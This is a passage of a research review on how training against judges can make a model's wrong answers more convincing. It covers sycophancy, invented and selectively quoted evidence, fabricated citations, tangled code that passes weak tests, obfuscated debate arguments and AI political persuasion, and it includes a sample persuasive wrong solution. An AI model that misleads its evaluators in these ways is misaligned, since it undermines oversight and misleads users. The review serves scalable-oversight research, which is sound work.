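A generator's mistakes can become harder for people to spot even if its reward is accurate. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They had 65 volunteers check claims about the images. Five people checked each claim, with a limit of 20 seconds. The researchers classed a false claim as *obvious* if at least four of the five judged it correctly. They classed it as *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds.

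The team then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method, rewarding answers that matched a reference. Accuracy rose from 53% to 81% on questions about obvious errors and from 33% to 57% on questions about elusive ones. Training removed 58% of the model's mistakes on the first kind of question but only 36% on the second. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, questions about elusive errors would account for 69% of the model's mistakes after training, up from 59% before.

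In a blinded study by Pang and colleagues, ten participants judged sentences that the researchers had found to contain errors. The sentences came from image descriptions, with 100 from each version of the model. Participants detected 70% of the original model's errors. The researchers report that errors were harder to detect after ordinary DAPO training. When the training penalized mistakes more heavily on questions that people find hard to check, participants detected more errors than with the original model, and did so faster.

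This kind of change can happen without the generator learning anything about persuasion, because training fixes the obvious mistakes first, much as best-of-n selection removes the obvious errors in the 2/93/5 example. It also differs from the change in the study by Wen and colleagues, who compared wrong answers to the same questions, whereas Pang and colleagues compared whatever errors each model made. Since all of the sentences contained errors, their study also can't show whether participants were better at telling true sentences from false ones or just more inclined to reject sentences.

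### Medical questions and readers who answer first

Explanations can lead people to accept more of a model's answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants in groups of 25 judged whether each of eight AI answers was correct and earned a \$0.25 bonus for each correct judgment. Those who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, judged more answers to be correct. The same model generated the answers for every group, so the experiment measures the effect of presentation, not training.

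Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, come closer to a test of training with knowledgeable readers. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 judgments, their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The low initial accuracy suggests that many were not practising physicians.

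Two of the eight models were versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained only to imitate good answers and the other trained further on preferences with DPO. They were equally accurate, at about 50%.

| Effect on participants' answers | Imitation only | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6.6% | 3.2% |

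The percentage in the last row halved, whereas it should have risen if preference training had made this model's errors more persuasive. But people also changed their answers less often in general, and there were only about ten harmful changes with the first version and five with the second, too few to establish a difference in either direction. The experiment therefore did not show the effect that Wen and colleagues reported, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

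The procedure may also have protected the participants, because a person who has already committed to an answer can compare the model's analysis with it, as Zhou's judge could when it had to solve the problem first. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong. This rate isn't directly comparable with the false-positive rates of 65% and 70% for questions about passages, partly because it leaves out everyone who started with a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues did not test a group that read the analysis before answering, so how much the procedure helped is unknown.

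## Features that make wrong answers convincing

A car drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The trip out takes two hours and the trip back one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. Here is a wrong answer written plainly, with the error in bold:

> The average speed is **(30 + 60) / 2** = 45 km/h.

Here is the same error written persuasively:

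> The key is that the car covers exactly the same distance in each direction. **Each speed therefore counts equally towards the average.** This gives (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. As a check, 45 lies exactly halfway between 30 and 60, as it must for a symmetrical journey. The average speed is definitely 45 km/h.

The car spends twice as long at the slower speed, so that speed should count double. The second version is longer and more confidently worded than the first, gives a false reason for the faulty step, and includes a check that only repeats the calculation. Researchers have to change one addition at a time to find out which ones sway a judge.

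Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran tests of this kind on three recent language models. For each of three features, they had another model rewrite 500 pairs of answers so that only the wrong answer had the feature. A fourth test, on length, came from an earlier study. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

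| Feature of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Assertive phrasing | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

All of these tests used altered answers, so the judge might have made some of the mistakes anyway. That can't explain much of Claude's result on citations, because those questions came from the same dataset as the test of assertive phrasing, where Claude was almost always right.

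### Length and detail

The simplest way to isolate the effect of length is to add text that carries no information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to different answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Better judges are less swayed by padding, but it still affects them.

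People like longer answers too, up to a point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers' ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. This is only a correlation, and the longer answers may well have been more useful. They also describe a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work by Saito and colleagues suggesting that language-model judges favour length even more than people do.

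Optimization often makes answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported an early case, summarized by Wen and colleagues, in which a generator trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality. The extra length can also be harmless. In one training run in *SanSi* (2026), answers to factual questions grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words on average, while the share of correct answers barely changed (37.0% before, 37.5% after).

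Training does not always make answers longer. It lengthened the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but the wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted became shorter.

### Assertive tone

Hosking and colleagues varied tone by giving the generators hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and could look up claims online. The three researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves, about 60 answers per style. The figures below exclude answers in which the generator refused the request.

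| Instruction to the generator | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. The sample was small, so the true error rates are uncertain. Cautious answers may have had fewer errors only because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But even if the true rates were equal, crowdworkers would have marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

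Recent model judges are much less sensitive to tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scores judges on their susceptibility to several features, with higher scores being worse. For assertiveness, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.3, DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5.9. Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that tone has little effect on newer judges.

Hedging may affect model judges and people differently. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not. In Hosking and colleagues' study, however, people rated the cautious answers lowest. This is probably because the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault did.

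The evidence that optimization makes answers more assertive is weak. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and perceived quality, so training a generator on ratings would tend to reward assertive answers. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. But the two models differ in size, data and developer, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

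### Agreement with the user

A model that tells users what they want to hear is *sycophantic*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the preference data that developers train on. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, and then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

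Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the feature's strength. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped. No feature moved the probability by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. These small effects add up, though, and an answer with four features of that strength would win 72% of the time.

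*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) weakens this account. In three preference datasets, including the one from 2023, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and many pairs were tied. The largest differences often came from cases where agreeing was appropriate, so some of the 2023 effect may come from cases where the user was right.

Sharma and colleagues also tested replies that agree with users who are wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, generated 4,096 replies to each that supported the user's belief, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher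 45% of the time. Much of the 95% must therefore reflect a preference for detailed replies over bare ones.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were choosing between two well-written arguments on subjects they didn't know. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

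As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n selection with the same reward model, however, made repeating such mistakes less common.

In another test, the team told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge would have chosen a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because none of the replies in those cases was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, so it rejected a truthful reply in roughly half of all the hardest cases.

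### Invented and selective evidence

Wen and colleagues read the arguments that had misled their evaluators and the evaluators' reasons for their verdicts. Both the starting generator and the trained one made up evidence for wrong answers. The starting generator's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the trained generator's more convincing.

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals. The trained generator gave the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. It supported this with an apparent quotation that gave figures, in billions of dollars, for the benefit to the British and US economies. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. Even if accurate, the figures would not support the answer, because a gain to the national economy is not income for publishers.

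The generator received at most about a tenth of the passage during training, and the reward model couldn't check its quotations, so the generator could do little except invent evidence. The examples show that invented evidence can persuade people who have the source in front of them, but not that a generator with the full text would also invent it.

Selective quotation is harder to expose, because a reader who checks the quotation will find it in the text and may not check further. In a question about a science-fiction story, the correct answer was that robots ruled Earth. The trained generator argued that aliens did, and quoted fragments of the story that seemed to support this.

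Wen and colleagues don't say how often each kind of evidence appeared or how many wrong verdicts it caused. To measure its effect on verdicts, they would have to remove the evidence from some of the arguments, change nothing else, and show both versions to new evaluators.

### Citations and formatting

Fabricated citations reduced accuracy the most in Yin and colleagues' tests. When wrong answers mentioned studies and institutions that supposedly supported them, Gemma did no better than guessing. A warning in the prompt about false authority raised Gemma's accuracy to 74.8% and Claude's to 90.6%.

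Asking Claude to review its verdicts helped less than warning it in advance. Of the 106 pairs it had judged wrongly, it got 62 right with the warning but corrected only 28 after a review. In the uncorrected cases, it typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Its inability to look up the source therefore doesn't fully explain the errors.

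Other tests give quite different rates. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports a susceptibility to authority of only 3.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Opus 4.6. Yin and colleagues' wrong answers were full of scholarly language, which may have made their test harder. Formatting, by contrast, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst weakness, with a score of 22.1, but it hardly affected Opus 4.6. The formatting test for Opus 4.6 used grade-school arithmetic, where a capable judge can work out the answer whatever the layout.

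According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as language models.

Access to the facts doesn't always protect a judge from false authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with access to a database that confirmed all 200 rows had been transferred correctly, but still failed the work after reading a false note from a supposed expert. It passed the same work without the note.

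None of these studies trained a generator, so they can't show whether optimization increases citations or formatting. Wang and colleagues provide partial evidence. They planted a bonus for a specific layout, and the generator slowly learned to exploit it in one of two tasks.

### Consistent arguments and tangled programs

The starting generator in Wen and colleagues' study often contradicted itself when defending wrong answers. In one argument, it defended option A at first and option B by the end, and the evaluator noticed. The trained generator tended to defend the same option throughout. Evaluators also frequently recognized the starting generator's faulty inferences about cause and effect, but the trained generator's were subtler.

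Consistency is useful evidence of correctness in ordinary answers, because writers who don't understand a subject often contradict themselves. It is much weaker evidence once a generator has learned to avoid contradictions. Model judges may also rely on consistency. *Reward Under Attack* cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that process reward models often respond more to superficial consistency than to whether one step follows from another.

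In programming, the trained generator's mistakes were harder to see because its code was harder to read. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, the small named blocks that divide a program into readable parts. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on three to five tests they wrote themselves. The trained generator's incorrect programs often passed all of these tests, while the starting generator's typically failed the first one.

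In one example, the trained generator's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting generator's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made its mistake easy to find. The trained generator also wrote fewer lines with obvious flaws, such as reading past the end of a list.

The training reward directly encouraged some of this, because it depended on passing the two easiest tests. The limit on program length may have partly caused the tangled structure. The study didn't test clearer versions of the same faulty programs, so it can't separate the effect of structure from that of passing simple tests.

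In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, complicated language alone did not hide factual errors from crowdworkers. They marked errors about as often in complex answers (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%), even though the researchers found fewer in the complex answers (18.6% compared with 25.0%). Complicated language did hide repetition, which crowdworkers marked in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%.

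### Removing style from the score

Developers can correct for length or formatting with a regression like the one Sharma and colleagues used. They estimate the weight of each style feature and compare answers as if those features were equal. Suppose model A's answers win 65% of comparisons with model B's (log-odds of 0.62). If A's extra length accounts for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.22 gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

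This correction assumes that the extra length has no value. If A's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the correction penalizes A for the warning. The weights also come from a particular set of answers, and a generator may learn to exploit features that nobody included in the regression. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, their models still showed overoptimization.

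Rephrasing an answer tests many features of style at once. In the *Reward Under Attack* experiment described earlier, rephrasing removed 43% of the reward that a generator had gained in training, lowering the score of its solutions by 0.17. In a previous test of two larger process reward models, rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the average score by only 0.01 to 0.02. A judge can therefore appear insensitive to style on ordinary answers and still reward style heavily in answers from a generator trained against it.

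However, the 43% comes from a smaller reward model, Skywork-1.5B, which the rewording tests on ordinary solutions did not include. If rewording the untrained generator's solutions had also lowered their scores by 0.05 points, the share of the gain due to learned style would be 30%. Gupta and Joshi cite the result as evidence about process reward models in general, but one training run is not enough to support that claim.

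Benchmark designers can also check in advance whether style gives the answer away. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell good answers from bad ones by style alone, and none exceeded 65% accuracy. Reward models' preferences also persisted after the answers were paraphrased. Checks like these make a benchmark fairer, but a generator trained later may develop a style that the benchmark doesn't contain.

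### Errors of substance

Without its confident tone, extra sentences and fake check, the persuasive solution is the same as the plain one, which still gives the wrong answer of 45 km/h. Perfectly correcting for style would give both versions the same score, but that score could still be too high.

Changing the style also doesn't correct several of the errors described above. Rewording an argument doesn't restore a paragraph it left out, and tidying a program makes its mistake easier to find but doesn't fix it. Zhou's generator produced short, orderly solutions with wrong sums, so there was little style to remove.

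Some judges have trouble detecting substantive errors even when nobody has optimized against them. *Reward Under Attack* inserted a false assumption into otherwise ordinary solutions. The average score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model fell by only 0.15. Rewording had almost no effect on either model's scores, so a test of style alone would have rated them about equally reliable.

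To catch an error of substance, a judge has to do some of the work that the answer appears to be based on. In the car example, the judge has to work out that the journey takes three hours and divide 120 km by three. To check a program, the judge has to run tests that the generator had no access to, and to check an argument about a story, it has to read the parts of the story not quoted in the argument.

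## Persuasion and debate studies on whether convincing is easier than being correct

In nearly all the training experiments described so far, nobody argued against the generator. It gave an answer, and a judge accepted or rejected it. A wrong answer might do much worse if an equally capable opponent earned a reward for exposing the mistake.

### The argument that truth has an advantage

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through zero-sum debate. Two agents answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

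The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent that defends a wrong answer will usually lose to an opponent who points out the flaw. The best strategy for both agents is then to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and to bring up anything the other has left out. A judge who doesn't know the answer can still decide the debate by settling the last point in dispute.

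An opponent can also save the judge much of the work. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Irving and colleagues describe this saving using computational complexity. A judge with limited time can confirm answers to problems in the class NP, which have short, checkable solutions. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger.

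*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But these debaters could only select evidence, whereas a debater that writes sentences can also invent evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates.

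### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate and so can't adjust its meaning to fit.

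The team found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments containing a flaw whose location neither debater knows. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that it is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, five out of ten will be false on average, and all ten will be true only about once in 1,000 times. The opponent can be almost certain that the argument fails without being able to say where.

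Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring it. The dishonest debater can then divide each range again.

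An opponent who can't locate the flaw loses the advantage that debate was supposed to provide. In the calculation with 1,048,576 steps, an opponent who guessed at each of the 20 divisions would reach the faulty step about once in a million debates. In all the others, the judge would check a correct step and find no error.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be equally long. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 parts each when they were less than half complete. Where the judge had to decide, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

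Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a flaw in the dishonest argument proves little. They found nothing similar that the honest debater could point to in the physics arguments, and they believe they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. This shows that people can build such arguments on purpose, but not whether models would learn to do so in training. The tactic may also matter less in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater has simpler tricks.

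### An opponent that only estimates probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the opponent an easier task. One model, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true but doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and breaks down that subclaim in the next round. In the final round, a human judges whether the remaining claim is true.

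The prover's reward in each round is

$$w\,s\,(v-\hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. The prover sets $s$ to 1 if it considers this too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The value $v$ is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. Before the final round, the rules determine $v$ by drawing the truth of the new subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities, so the prover can profit when the estimator contradicts itself. The weight $w$ grows from round to round.

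Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability and rejects the conclusion because one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and a human then checks it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average gain of zero. To gain on average, the prover would need better information than the estimator about where the flaw is, but an obfuscated argument depends on nobody having that information.

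Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low and uses only moderately more computation. An honest prover, on the other hand, can secure a positive average reward against any estimator if two conditions hold. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

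$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$.

Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, a critic has to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies. If the critic picks them at random, each has a 25% chance of being discredited, so $\rho=4$. A proof with ten essential steps is less stable. If one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so $\rho=10$.

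Stability determines how much training is needed. With $d$ rounds, training takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to produce a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if $\rho=4$ and 100,000 if $\rho=10$. An opponent who challenged one of ten subclaims at random in each round would also need about 100,000 debates, so the new rules don't reduce the training needed for the ten-step proof. If the designers choose a smaller $\rho$ than a correct argument has, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that mathematical claims could instead come with proofs that a computer can check.

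The limit on the estimator's computation also offers limited reassurance, because it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it uses the correct answers to construct it, so training might not find it. Three of the researchers also had to correct the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The result is a serious reply to the obfuscated-argument problem for claims supported by many pieces of evidence, but it is purely theoretical.

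### Experiments with debaters and single advisers

In the first human experiments on reading questions, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns about passages from the QuALITY dataset. According to Michael and colleagues, these debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then used stories from the same dataset but allowed longer exchanges and let judges ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but less accurate when single advisers were, which is consistent with the truth-advantage argument.

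The size of debate's lead depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Judges rejected the wrong answer in 60% of the sessions with a dishonest adviser, so an overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% with an honest one. If an adviser argued for the right answer 90% of the time and judges behaved the same way, their accuracy would be

$$0.9\times 0.88+0.1\times 0.60\approx 0.85$$

which is about the same as with debate. A judge who simply believed this adviser would be right 90% of the time. Debate is therefore most valuable when a developer has little reason to trust the adviser.

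Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which argued about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, compared with answering without help. Both kinds of judges did worse with a single adviser than with debate. Optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness, partly through best-of-n selection, made the judges more accurate. This is probably because the story contains more good evidence for the right answer, so a more skilled debater can make a stronger case for it. The judges could also see which quotations were genuine.

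In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts, and model judges became more accurate. They also trained models to persuade a judge without an opponent, and found no such improvement. This is the most direct evidence that an opponent changes what optimization for persuasiveness produces, although both experiments used reading questions with two given answers.

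Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with language models as judges. Debate outperformed single advisers on every kind of task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only in reading tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. When debaters and advisers could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but less than in earlier studies.

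These results support a truth advantage mainly where one side can point to a passage that settles the question. None of them shows how well debate would work against obfuscated arguments, which are most dangerous when no such passage exists.

### Persuading people about political issues

Persuasion studies, unlike debate studies, have no opponent, and they usually have no answer key. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how conversations with 19 language models changed the political views of nearly 77,000 people. One of its methods for increasing persuasion was a form of best-of-n, in which a reward model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended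 to make its claims less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026 under a slightly different title. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

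| Human persuaders | Change in attitude, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI remained more persuasive than the coached debaters until the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages from an average of 294 words to about 55, the length that debaters wrote.

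The number of claims the AI made seems to explain most of its advantage. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If participants had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Participants also had little sense of when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

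In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers. The canvassers had worked for a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity.

These studies show that text can easily influence people, but persuading someone of an opinion differs from getting them to accept a wrong answer. A policy proposal has no correct rating, and someone who supports it more after reading 37 claims may have learned something true. Participants also had no reward for being right and no opposing speaker. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a user who accepts a faulty program or a wrong diagnosis may act on it long before the effect fades.

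The results on false claims are more directly relevant to convincing wrong answers, because optimizing a generator for persuasion would do little to keep its claims accurate if false ones persuade readers just as much. Accuracy still varied widely in the 2026 study, and some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A persuader can be highly persuasive with or without making false claims.

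### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to reject

Questions with known answers provide a more direct test of whether a capable generator can get a judge to accept its wrong answers. In the mathematics comparison by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, rejected 68% of the weaker generator's wrong solutions and 17% of the stronger generator's. Judges also tended to reject a smaller share of stronger generators' wrong answers to questions about general knowledge and logical reasoning.

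When a strong generator missed a case early on, the rest of its solution tended to be consistent with the mistake, so the judge had little to object to.

Harder problems made judges reject more correct answers, but did not consistently change how many wrong answers they accepted. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In a sample of wrongful rejections on hard problems, 39% contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

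A judge is most useful when the generator is neither very weak nor very strong. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the judge. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B before judging, but only 2.5 points less accurate among the answers GPT-4o accepted. The gap shrank because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did as a judge.

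Gupta and Joshi cite the drop from 68% to 17% as a warning that a judge's error rates may change during training. But neither generator had trained against the judge, and Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is Zhou's self-training experiment with DPO, in which the judge accepted more wrong answers even though the generator had not improved at arithmetic. A generator's errors can become harder to detect when it becomes more skilled or when it is optimized against a judge, and ordinary training may do both.

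### Conditions that favour truth or persuasion

Whether optimization makes answers more accurate or only more convincing depends heavily on how often the generator can find a correct answer. A generator that can solve a problem may earn more approval by solving it, but one that can't can gain approval only by making a wrong answer look better. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues' generator learned to mislead people without becoming more accurate, whereas accuracy rose in the later experiment that supplied the full story. An adviser who must defend a randomly assigned answer is in the same position as the weak generator whenever that answer is wrong, which is half the time, however capable the adviser is.

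The outcome also depends on what the judge can check. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they conflict with arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, while others take as much expertise to detect as the correct answer takes to produce. The limit has a simple mathematical form. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of whatever the judge can observe about correct and wrong answers. Then every judge satisfies

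$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\le \mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose a judge can see only whether an argument contains a genuine quotation, and 80% of correct arguments and 70% of wrong ones do. No rule based on that observation can achieve a discrimination above 10 points. Better reasoning doesn't help such a judge, but reading the passage would.

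An opponent can supply the missing evidence only if it can find the flaw and show it to the judge. In a debate about a story, a single quotation may be enough. An honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument may know that the answer is wrong but be unable to show the judge a specific flaw. Prover–estimator debate would let the opponent express that doubt as a probability, if the honest arguments for correct answers are stable.

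An opponent is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Most debate experiments hide this problem because the researchers supply two answers, one of them correct, and assign a debater to each, so someone always argues for the truth. On an open question, two copies of the same model may both believe the same wrong answer, and a judge from the same model family may find it plausible too. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which checking by a model from a different family was particularly effective. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that researchers must measure a judge's blind spots using errors from the generator it judges, because errors from other models or errors invented for the test may not reveal them. By the same reasoning, a debating opponent that refutes every mistake planted by researchers may still overlook the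 ones it would have made itself.

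## Case reports from deployed systems and public leaderboards

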